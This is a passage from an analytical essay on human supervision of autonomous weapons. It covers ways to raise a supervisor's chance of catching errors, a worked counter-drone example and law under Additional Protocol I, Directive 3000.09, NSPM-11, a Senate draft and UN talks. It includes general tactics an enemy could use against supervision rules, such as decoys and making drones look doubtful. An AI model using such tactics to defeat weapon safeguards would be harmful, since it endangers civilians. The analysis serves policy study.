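| Limit on shots before a pause | *t*, for later mistakes | A pause in the middle of a raid | Arithmetic |
| Alerts ranked by doubt | *n* | None for the weapon | Studies of displays that show uncertainty |
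| More supervisors per weapon | *t* and *n* | None unless they must agree | Queueing theory; a disappointing Patriot test in 2006 |
| Injected test errors | *n* | None if test tracks vanish when an attack begins | Experiments on rare and expected errors |
| Longer crew training | All three | None | Small trials, and practice in other jobs |

Supervisors can act earlier, and disrupt the defence less, when they have more points at which to step in. A gunner who can change one track's classification, or take it off the target list, can stop one shot without giving up the whole defence, and so has less reason to hesitate.

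The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, by the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp, proposes something similar for weapons that normally run with no human involvement. They expect states to field such weapons and want designers to build in "reentry" pathways that let commanders take back control. To show why this matters, they cite a Soviet officer who declined to report a warning of an incoming nuclear attack that his computer rated as highly reliable but that turned out to be false.

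Jensen and Sharp realise that a pathway is useless if nobody dares to use it. They expect people to defer to these weapons more as the weapons get better, so they want militaries to stress constantly that stepping in can be right. But they would also hold people responsible for overrides that turn out badly, unless the circumstances justified them. That exception is sensible, but a gunner with five seconds to decide cannot be sure how an investigator will later judge the decision. The threat of punishment could therefore lower *a*, the share that the pathway was meant to raise.

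A supervisor also needs a display that makes mistakes visible. According to Puscas, an interface must let operators observe the system's status, predict its behaviour and influence it. It should show which mode the weapon is in, when the weapon is near the limits of what it can handle, and how to take over. A prominent mode display might have saved the F/A-18 in 2003, when the tactical director did not know, or forgot, that the batteries were in automatic mode.

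Puscas also describes proposals for systems that prompt a person for help when they cannot classify something. Some studies have found that people perform better, including when they take over from the system, if the display shows how uncertain it is. But a bare percentage can make the job harder. If the screen shows an 87 percent probability that a target is legitimate, the supervisor still has to decide whether that is enough and what the remaining 13 percent means. A crew under attack may not have time to read a longer explanation.

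Ranking alerts by how uncertain the system is avoids some of this, because the supervisor only needs to know where to look first. But a mistake made with high confidence, such as the damaged fighter, would be at the bottom of the list, where the supervisor is least likely to look.

Adding supervisors reduces the number of engagements that go ahead because no one is free to stop them. The extra supervisors help less if their warnings do not reach the person who can stop the shot, as happened on the *Gettysburg*. Hawley and Mares report that Army aircrews performed significantly better after training in how to coordinate and back each other up. They think missile crews could benefit from such training too.

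Injected test errors are false tracks or deliberate misclassifications that an instructor puts on the screen during a normal watch. People miss fewer errors when errors are more common, and a supervisor who has stopped ten test errors may hesitate less over a real one. Airport security software similarly adds pictures of fictitious weapons to X-ray scans. With a live weapon, the test must not be able to cause a launch, and the crew must never dismiss a real missile as a test.

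### Draft procedures from Australia

Some proposals would change what people do and leave the machine alone. In 2026 The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, published an article about commanders who have 90 seconds to approve a strike that AI has recommended. In its opening scenario, the legal officer gets 30 of those seconds. The article offers five draft procedures for units to try out:

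- The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the AI model and the source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each one.
- Someone flags targets if the model's training data is suspect. The flag does not stop the strike but changes the paperwork and the later review.
- A second person must approve strikes above a set level of risk, within a fixed maximum delay.
- The legal officer works through five questions with the commander.
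- The unit keeps a record of each strike for review, including the model and the checks that people made.

Reading out a confidence score confirms only that the commander heard it. The legal officer's first question is more useful, because answering it requires using evidence from outside the AI to judge whether the target is lawful. That kind of check could have exposed a wrong name on Lavender's list.

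All five procedures would take too long to carry out between two shots of an automatic gun. But a commander could go through the questions before switching the gun on, and again whenever its authority to fire came up for renewal. The fixed maximum delay is also worth copying, because a unit would have to decide beforehand how long to wait for a second opinion.

### Thirty drones and a helicopter

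This example, with invented numbers, combines several of these measures. A counter-drone battery defends a power station. It may fire without approval at any track that its radar and camera both classify as a known type of attack drone, unless the track transmits a civil or friendly code. If the sensors disagree, or the camera cannot see the object, the battery must hold fire until a supervisor approves firing on it. The battery's authority to fire lapses after ten shots or five minutes, whichever comes first. An officer can renew it, which restarts both counts, after spending 15 seconds checking what the battery has just shot at.

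Thirty drones come into range at about the same time. The battery launches one interceptor every five seconds and never misses, but any drone it has not fired at within 150 seconds gets through. The camera confirms 24 of the drones. Smoke hides the other six, along with an ambulance helicopter flying low from the same direction with a broken transponder. The supervisor has to examine these seven held tracks and needs 20 seconds for each.

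| Seconds | Battery | People |
|---|---|---|
| 0–45 | Fires at ten confirmed drones | The supervisor releases two held drones |
| 45–60 | Cannot fire | The officer checks the ten shots and renews; the supervisor releases a third drone |
| 60–105 | Fires at ten more confirmed drones | The supervisor finds the helicopter on a list of medical flights and keeps it on hold, then releases a fourth drone |
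| 105–120 | Cannot fire | The officer renews again; the supervisor releases a fifth drone |
| 120–150 | Fires at the last four confirmed drones and three released ones | The supervisor releases the sixth drone |

The helicopter survives, but three drones hit the power station. The next table shows what happens when the rules are removed one at a time, to identify which rule saved the helicopter and which let the drones through.

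| Rules | Drones destroyed | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| None; fires at every track | 30 | Shot down |
| Ten-shot limit only | 26 or 27 | Shot down, unless it is among the four tracks left at the end |
| Hold only | 30 | Survives |
| Hold and ten-shot limit | 27 | Survives |

In this case the hold saves the helicopter without delaying the battery, because the supervisor examines the doubtful tracks while the battery is busy with the confirmed ones. The battery needs approval to fire on a doubtful track, so the helicopter would have survived even if the supervisor had never got to it. For the same reason, the supervisor should start with the doubtful tracks that will arrive soonest. Ranking by doubt matters more under a veto, where the battery fires on tracks the supervisor hasn't examined.

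In this raid, the ten-shot limit lets three drones through and does nothing for the helicopter. It protects instead against a flaw in the strict criteria. Suppose that 20 friendly drones return the next day and look enough like the enemy's to meet the criteria. The battery could destroy all 20 without a limit, but with one it can destroy at most ten before the officer has to look at what it has been hitting.

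The officer could avoid the delay by starting each check after the seventh shot, so that the renewal arrives just as the tenth interceptor leaves. The battery would then destroy all 30 drones. But the officer would have checked only seven of the ten shots, and someone who renews in the middle of every raid may soon do it automatically.

The five-minute limit has no effect until the raid is over. The officer last renewed the authority two minutes into the attack, so it expires at seven minutes. If the helicopter takes off with its patients at ten minutes, the battery cannot fire at it, even if the software now mistakes it for a drone.

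### What an enemy could do about it

An enemy who knows the rules can try to make every drone doubtful, for example by fitting reflectors that change its radar echo or by attacking in fog. The supervisor then has 31 held tracks and can examine only seven in the time available, so at least 23 drones get through. Four supervisors could examine 28. If the commander responds by loosening the strict criteria or dropping the hold, the helicopter is in danger again. The hold is practical only while doubtful tracks are fairly rare.

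An enemy could also exploit the pauses by sending ten cheap decoys to use up the battery's shots and timing the real attack for the gap. Each renewal delays the next shot by ten seconds, in which a drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 500 metres and a missile flying at 300 covers three kilometres. Two batteries that pause at different times would close the gap, and varying the limit would make the pauses harder to predict. Commanders could also raise the limit when they expect a large raid, but this would allow more wrong shots if the criteria turn out to be flawed.

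Hawley's doubt that any training is adequate applies even without a clever enemy. He describes current weapons as stuck on a "dangerous middle ground", because the automation still needs people to intervene and people do this badly. He also warns that rote training makes operators as brittle as the software, so they fail in the same unusual cases.

Hawley does not think the problem is hopeless. He points to organisations that stay wary for years in dangerous, unpredictable work, such as nuclear submarine crews and aircraft carrier deck crews. Their record makes the defenders' reply more plausible. But submarine crews actively run their boats, while a missile crew may spend months watching a machine that is nearly always right.

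This doubt applies less to measures that work by default. An automatic hold or a lapsed authority stops the weapon even if its supervisor is asleep, whereas ranked alerts, test errors and longer training all depend on someone paying attention.

### Measuring the catch rate

A unit cannot get the catch rate from combat records, so it has to measure the rate in exercises by planting wrong engagements that the crew does not expect. For each one, the unit should record how long the supervisor had to stop the shot, whether they showed any sign of doubt, and whether they stopped it. Those records give *t*, *n* and *a* separately, so the unit can tell whether it needs an earlier warning, a better display or a crew that is more willing to act.

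The test also has to count the correct engagements that supervisors block or delay, since a crew that vetoed every engagement would catch every error. Some of the planted errors should share a cause, to show how many wrong shots the weapon fires before someone switches it off. Drzymala and colleagues recommend standard measures of supervisory skill for Patriot crews, to supplement outcomes such as whether the crew destroyed the missile or avoided fratricide.

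A few trials give only a rough estimate of how often a crew catches errors. If a crew stops 18 of 20 planted errors, its measured catch rate is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that its true rate is above 90 percent, a crew would have to stop 29 errors in a row. If each scenario can be used only three times, that requires at least ten scenarios, each different enough that the crew cannot anticipate the error.

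If planted errors are more common than real ones, the measured catch rate will probably be too high. A unit could therefore plant errors at several frequencies and see how fast the catch rate falls as they become rarer. It should also test crews late in long watches and during simulated raids, including some designed to flood the doubtful category.

Finally, the unit should run the same scenarios without a supervisor. If the supervised weapon mistakenly engages four fewer targets but lets through 20 more real threats, supervision has worked only if those four mistakes would have done more harm than the 20 threats.

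## Can law and responsibility rest on decisions made in advance?

Using a weapon without a supervisor could be unlawful even if an exercise showed that it does less harm that way, because the law of war governs how people decide to attack as well as what they hit. If the law requires someone to judge each attack as it happens, a captain cannot comply just by setting careful limits the day before.

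### What the law asks of an attacker

Most of the relevant duties are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules on attacks as customary law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which proposes building legal limits into AI systems, applies the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution to autonomous weapons.

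Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Article 57 of the protocol adds precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive.

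Many states take "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. A gunner with nine seconds therefore has to check less than a staff with a week. For the same reason, a captain who writes rules in port must take more care than a gunner under attack.

These duties protect civilians and people who are out of the fight, such as the wounded, but generally not a side's own pilots. Firing on the airliner might breach the duty of distinction. If the captain's gun destroys the damaged fighter, that is a disaster but not normally a breach of that duty. American policy is broader. The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as any use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target.

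### The case for lawful attacks with nobody in the loop

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American experts on military law, set out an influential legal defence of autonomous weapons in *Out of the Loop* (2013). In outline, they argue:

1. A weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is not unlawful in itself, because people can use it where there are no civilians, such as a remote desert or the open sea.
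2. Where civilians may be present, people can decide how certain the weapon must be before it fires.
3. Software can estimate civilian harm, much as American forces already do with a standard procedure.
4. People can weigh that harm against military advantage beforehand, by setting a cautious ceiling on civilian harm for each kind of target and adjusting it as the battle changes.
5. Whoever decides to use the weapon is responsible for using it only where it can comply with the law.

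The first step is hard to dispute, which is why few lawyers object to Phalanx. The fourth matters most. Schmitt and Thurnher doubted that machines would soon be able to judge military advantage alone, so their argument depends on people judging it in advance. Israeli officers described ceilings of this kind in Gaza, but setting a ceiling in advance does not make the number lawful.

### Judging many attacks at once

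Human Rights Watch took the opposing view in *Losing Humanity* (2012), arguing that proportionality calls for human judgment of the particular situation and that nobody can program a machine for every situation it might face.

Every judgment of proportionality is a prediction, because the legal test is based on expected harm and anticipated advantage. An artillery officer, for example, decides before knowing who will be near the target when the shell lands. The objection is therefore too strong if it means that people must know the circumstances before they can judge proportionality. However, the captain knows less about each attack than the artillery officer does, and decides on many attacks at once.

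Authorising many attacks at once can hide an unlawful one. Suppose a commander authorises drones to attack ten missile launchers anywhere in a district and expects ten civilian deaths. One death per launcher might be proportionate. But nine of the launchers turn out to be in empty fields, where the attacks kill no civilians, and the tenth is beside a crowded clinic, where the attack kills ten. Someone who judged that attack by itself might well have had to refuse it.

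The law gives some support to judging engagements together. Several states, including the United Kingdom, declared when they joined the protocol that military advantage means the advantage from an attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. But the protocol forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective. It sets no maximum size for an envelope, though one covering a town with ten scattered launchers would be hard to defend as a single attack.

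An advance judgment is easier to defend legally when the attacks it covers are alike. The captain's gun mostly meets this condition, because firing on any object that fits the rules over open water poses about the same risk to civilians. The drones hunting for launchers do not, because the danger to civilians depends on where each launcher is.

### When the facts change

Armies lawfully fire shells they cannot recall, so the duty to cancel an attack can't mean that every weapon must be recallable. But the longer a weapon acts on an earlier decision, the more likely the facts are to have changed. In a simple model, civilians arrive near a target at random, on average once every five hours. The chance that some have arrived by *T* hours after the last human decision is 1 − e^(−*T*/5).

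| Weapon | Time since the last human decision | Chance that civilians have arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | 1 minute | 0.3% |
| Drone flying to a known target | 20 minutes | 6% |
| Envelope that expires after an hour | Up to 1 hour | Up to 18% |
| Long search | Up to 10 hours | Up to 86% |

A commander deciding whether to authorise a long search should assume that civilians will turn up and weigh the likely harm to them. That harm might make the whole mission disproportionate before it starts.

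The duty to cancel an attack applies when it "becomes apparent" that the facts have changed. On a narrow reading, this doesn't require anyone to cancel because of facts that nobody knows. A commander who sent drones out with no link would then owe less than one who kept watching them, which rewards ignorance. A more protective reading combines the phrase with another duty in Article 57, to take constant care to spare civilians. On this reading, if the commander could feasibly have kept a link, or given the drones a rule to break off when people appear, failing to do so might be a breach.

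The protocol does not specify that a person must do the cancelling. A drone that turns away when its camera detects a crowd could therefore help its commander comply. But this works only for changes that somebody foresaw and that the drone can detect.

Blycha and colleagues want to enforce such limits in the machine. Planners would pair paragraphs of an ordinary operation order with rules that a computer can apply, and load the rules before launch. A device on the machine would block any act outside them, even with the link down, and the machine's authority would lapse once it left its area or ran out of time. When contact returned, the device would send back a record of what it had allowed and blocked. Their worked example is a search and rescue drone in the mountains, and they leave lethal weapons to a later paper. The method works well for limits of area and time but less well for proportionality,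 because a computer can't test whether harm is "excessive" until a person has set a numerical limit.

Software updates can also undermine an advance decision. The protocol requires states to review the legality of new weapons, and Blycha and colleagues argue that a state should repeat the review if an update or learning in the field changes how a weapon behaves. Likewise, if engineers change the gun's software after the captain signs, the captain should have to sign again, because the first signature approved only the earlier version.

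### What a commander should have known

Under command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of crimes that their forces commit, even if they never ordered them. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires that a military commander had effective control over the forces, knew or in the circumstances should have known that they were committing crimes or about to, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes. Additional Protocol I has a narrower test of knowledge, which depends on the information the commander actually had.

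The doctrine of command responsibility fits machines poorly because it depends on a subordinate's crime. A drone that bombs a field hospital has no criminal intent, so it commits no crime. Prosecutors would need a human subordinate who committed one, such as an officer who launched the drones knowing that they could not recognise a hospital. They could instead treat the commander as the attacker and the drone as the weapon, but they would then normally have to prove intent or knowledge. Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, but the Rome Statute's general rule is stricter.

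Suppose test reports show a weapon mistaking hospitals for command posts one time in ten. A commander who has read them and still sends the weapon over a town with several hospitals is in serious legal danger. A commander who never read them should have known of the risk, but might escape conviction because the "should have known" standard applies to the crimes of subordinates, not the faults of weapons. If honest reports had put the error rate at one in a million, a commander who relied on them would probably not be guilty of any crime, even if the weapon hit a hospital.

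Commanders who did not ask about their weapons are the hardest to hold responsible. Miller's version of control, which requires commanders to understand their weapons and investigate surprises, would help because those who failed to do so would breach a clear duty. The state is responsible for what its armed forces do whether or not anyone is guilty, and the protocol can require it to pay compensation. This may help victims, but it gives an individual officer little reason to read the reports.

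### The supervisor who takes the blame

A court would rarely convict a nominal supervisor of a war crime. A gunner who had four seconds to decide and saw the symbol for a missile did not intend to kill civilians or know that the gun was about to kill them. But most military blame takes the form of a reprimand or a lost career rather than a criminal conviction, and it tends to fall on whoever was at the console. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18 in 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. The designers and trainers whose earlier decisions Hawley criticised were harder to single out.

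The human nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the people who built it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver.

American officials have not always placed responsibility on the same people. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one official as saying that responsibility for lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". At the United Nations, the American delegation also holds responsible those who design or approve the weapon, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The delegation's position is fairer, because if a weapon leaves too little time for a veto, the fault lies mainly with whoever accepted the veto as a safeguard.

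Blycha and colleagues explain that Australian policy requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each AI-enabled function, and a written record whenever accountability passes to another officer. This policy suits decisions made in advance, because a captain's signed rules show who decided what and when. Records of how long the supervisor had and what was on the screen would also protect a gunner who never had a real chance to intervene.

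### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's directive places much of the responsibility on senior officials, long before any fight. It limits engagements to the time and area that commanders intend. It also requires three officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development: the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the under secretary for policy, and the under secretary for research and engineering. A second approval is required before the military fields the weapon, with the department's head of acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

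At the first review, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for the risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second, they check that realistic tests and training support this, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended. They must repeat the reviews if the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially, or if the enemy is likely to use substantially different countermeasures.

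Weapons with a human supervisor are exempt from this senior review if they select only "materiel" targets, meaning objects and not people, and defend bases, vehicles or ships with people on them against time-critical or saturation attacks. A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and appropriate human judgment.

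The exemption is reasonable because these weapons have the least time to respond and usually have few civilians around them. But it also relies on the assumption that an operator's supervision reduces the risk, which Patriot's record gives reason to doubt. And a rule against targeting people does not protect the crew of an aircraft that the weapon has mistaken for a missile.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since passed a provision on the notification of such waivers (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). The directive does not cover mines, although they attack without a human decision at the time and can stay active for years.

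Officials often describe the directive as stricter than it is. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an Army colonel who said in 2021 that Pentagon policy required a human to authorise each engagement, and describes him as "simply wrong". In 2026, the official who spoke to NOTUS made the same error, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

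The Lieber Institute article is closer in reading the directive to require that people be able to intervene and override the weapon when necessary. The directive does require procedures for switching functions off, and it applies ethical principles that call for the ability to deactivate AI systems that misbehave. But it does not require a working link throughout every mission. An unmonitored weapon can comply if it stays within its limits and, when it can't, breaks off or requests operator input.

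### The revision that nobody outside has seen

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. According to CSIS, this is the first time the directive has been on a fixed revision cycle.

Blycha and colleagues report that, as of November, no public evidence showed whether the Pentagon had issued the update. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, and outsiders cannot tell whether a revision exists or, if it does, what it changed. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some of the new policy on military AI may stay secret.

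The memorandum sets out the policy that an update must follow. The government wants to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment while assuring that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Steerability" means the ability to shape a system's behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which fits both an envelope and a mission. "Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". That would cover a veto, but it might also cover a correction made after the first wrong engagement. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", but it does not stop the Pentagon from keeping that phrase in the directive.

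Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned the defense secretary a week later that a hurried revision could lead to more friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would restrict American bases or flights. If so, careful limits would protect American military power as well as civilians.

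Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous revision at the Pentagon and later helped run the aircraft experiments on automation bias, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. This is a good reason to expect adequate testing, but a reliable weapon can still carry out a badly written order. Horowitz does want Congress to write into law that humans are central to decisions to use force.

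### The Senate's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to do something like this in the draft defence bill it finished on 10 June. Liang reports that the bill would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and define it more closely. Autonomous weapons would have to allow supervision by human operators and include a way to intervene or end an engagement. They would also need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, monitoring data for operators, and records of how they select targets. The bill would make the directive's review process a legal requirement and forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

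The House committee's version mostly requires the Pentagon to update its own directive and leaves more of the detail to the department. In the summer of 2026, it was uncertain whether the Senate bill would pass Congress.

The Senate text comes closer than the directive to requiring a human on the loop. But by Liang's account it requires weapons to allow supervision, which may not mean that someone must supervise every attack. His summary also doesn't mention a minimum time for the operator to act, whereas ARI proposes five seconds. A gun that gave its supervisor two seconds to press a stop button might comply, although the supervisor would catch hardly any mistakes.

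A less prominent provision of the bill might do more good by creating a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Combat records contain few of the mistakes that supervisors prevent, so the repository could provide some of the missing evidence on the catch rate. The bill would also require the Pentagon's operational test office to make sure that the weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

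### Judgment or control at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. In 2019 they agreed on guiding principles, which the United States helped to draft. According to Blycha and colleagues, states affirmed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, and that the weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control. Mission command fits these principles because they require a chain of command but don't require a person to watch each attack.

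At the March 2026 session, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute. The standard would apply from a weapon's design through its use. The United States rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

The American delegation argues that the law of war already requires human judgment where it matters, in distinction, proportionality and precautions. This is plausible, but it doesn't settle how early that judgment may be made. The delegation also argues that a fixed standard would handicap forces whose enemies ignore it. That objection applies to almost any limit on weapons, and it is stronger for ship defence than for planned strikes that can wait. The delegation's last argument is that people remain accountable anyway,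 but a person can be answerable for a weapon without being able to direct it.

"Good faith" means only that people were honest, which is a weak standard on its own. The officer who spent 20 seconds confirming that a target was male may have acted in good faith. "Care" requires more, since a careful commander would ask whether the check could reveal a mistake. "Control" means that people could affect the outcome, which they can't do if the stop button works too late, however honest their intentions.

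States do not divide neatly by the terms they use. According to The Cove, one British policy document refers to "appropriate human oversight" and another to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care. The Cove also reports that 42 states backed meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025, and that Australia was not among them.

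The March session was part of a three-year effort to prepare recommendations for a review conference in November 2026. Some states wanted a binding agreement by then. The Lieber Institute's contributors expected the United States to keep arguing that existing law is enough.

### What each text would allow

The table considers each method by itself. The answers are interpretations and not rulings, and several depend on words that nobody has defined.

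| Text | Envelope with nobody watching | Veto | Mission given to a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Yes, if the attacks are alike and the facts are unlikely to change | Yes, though it helps civilians only if the supervisor can detect them | Only if people have already judged proportionality |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes, after senior review | Yes; some defensive weapons skip the senior review | Yes, after senior review, if the machine keeps to its limits |
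| NSPM-11 | Doubtful unless people can monitor and correct the weapon | Yes | Yes, with the same condition |
| Senate draft | Not unless the weapon also allows supervision | Yes, perhaps even with a very short window | Only if operators have a way to supervise and stop it |
| "Context-appropriate human judgment and control" | Perhaps at sea, probably not in a town | Probably, if the supervisor has time to judge | Doubtful if the machine chooses its own targets |
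| "Good faith human judgement and care" | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the commander has good reason to trust the machine |

A veto most easily meets a written legal requirement for human control, although the experiments and the combat record support it least when time is short. An envelope of limits set in advance may protect civilians better in those conditions, but it would not satisfy the Senate draft without a means of supervision. A law that requires only that a person be able to intervene may therefore favour a veto that rarely works over effective limits.

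Negotiators could avoid this by writing different requirements for different uses. The Lieber Institute article, which is sympathetic to American flexibility, still recommends minimum review procedures and stricter control for high-risk functions. Amoroso and Tamburrini's if-then rules are one model. For a gun defending a ship, a text could require narrow limits and a short duration, both approved by a named officer. For a drone searching a town, it could require a person to examine each target, with enough time and information to reject it.
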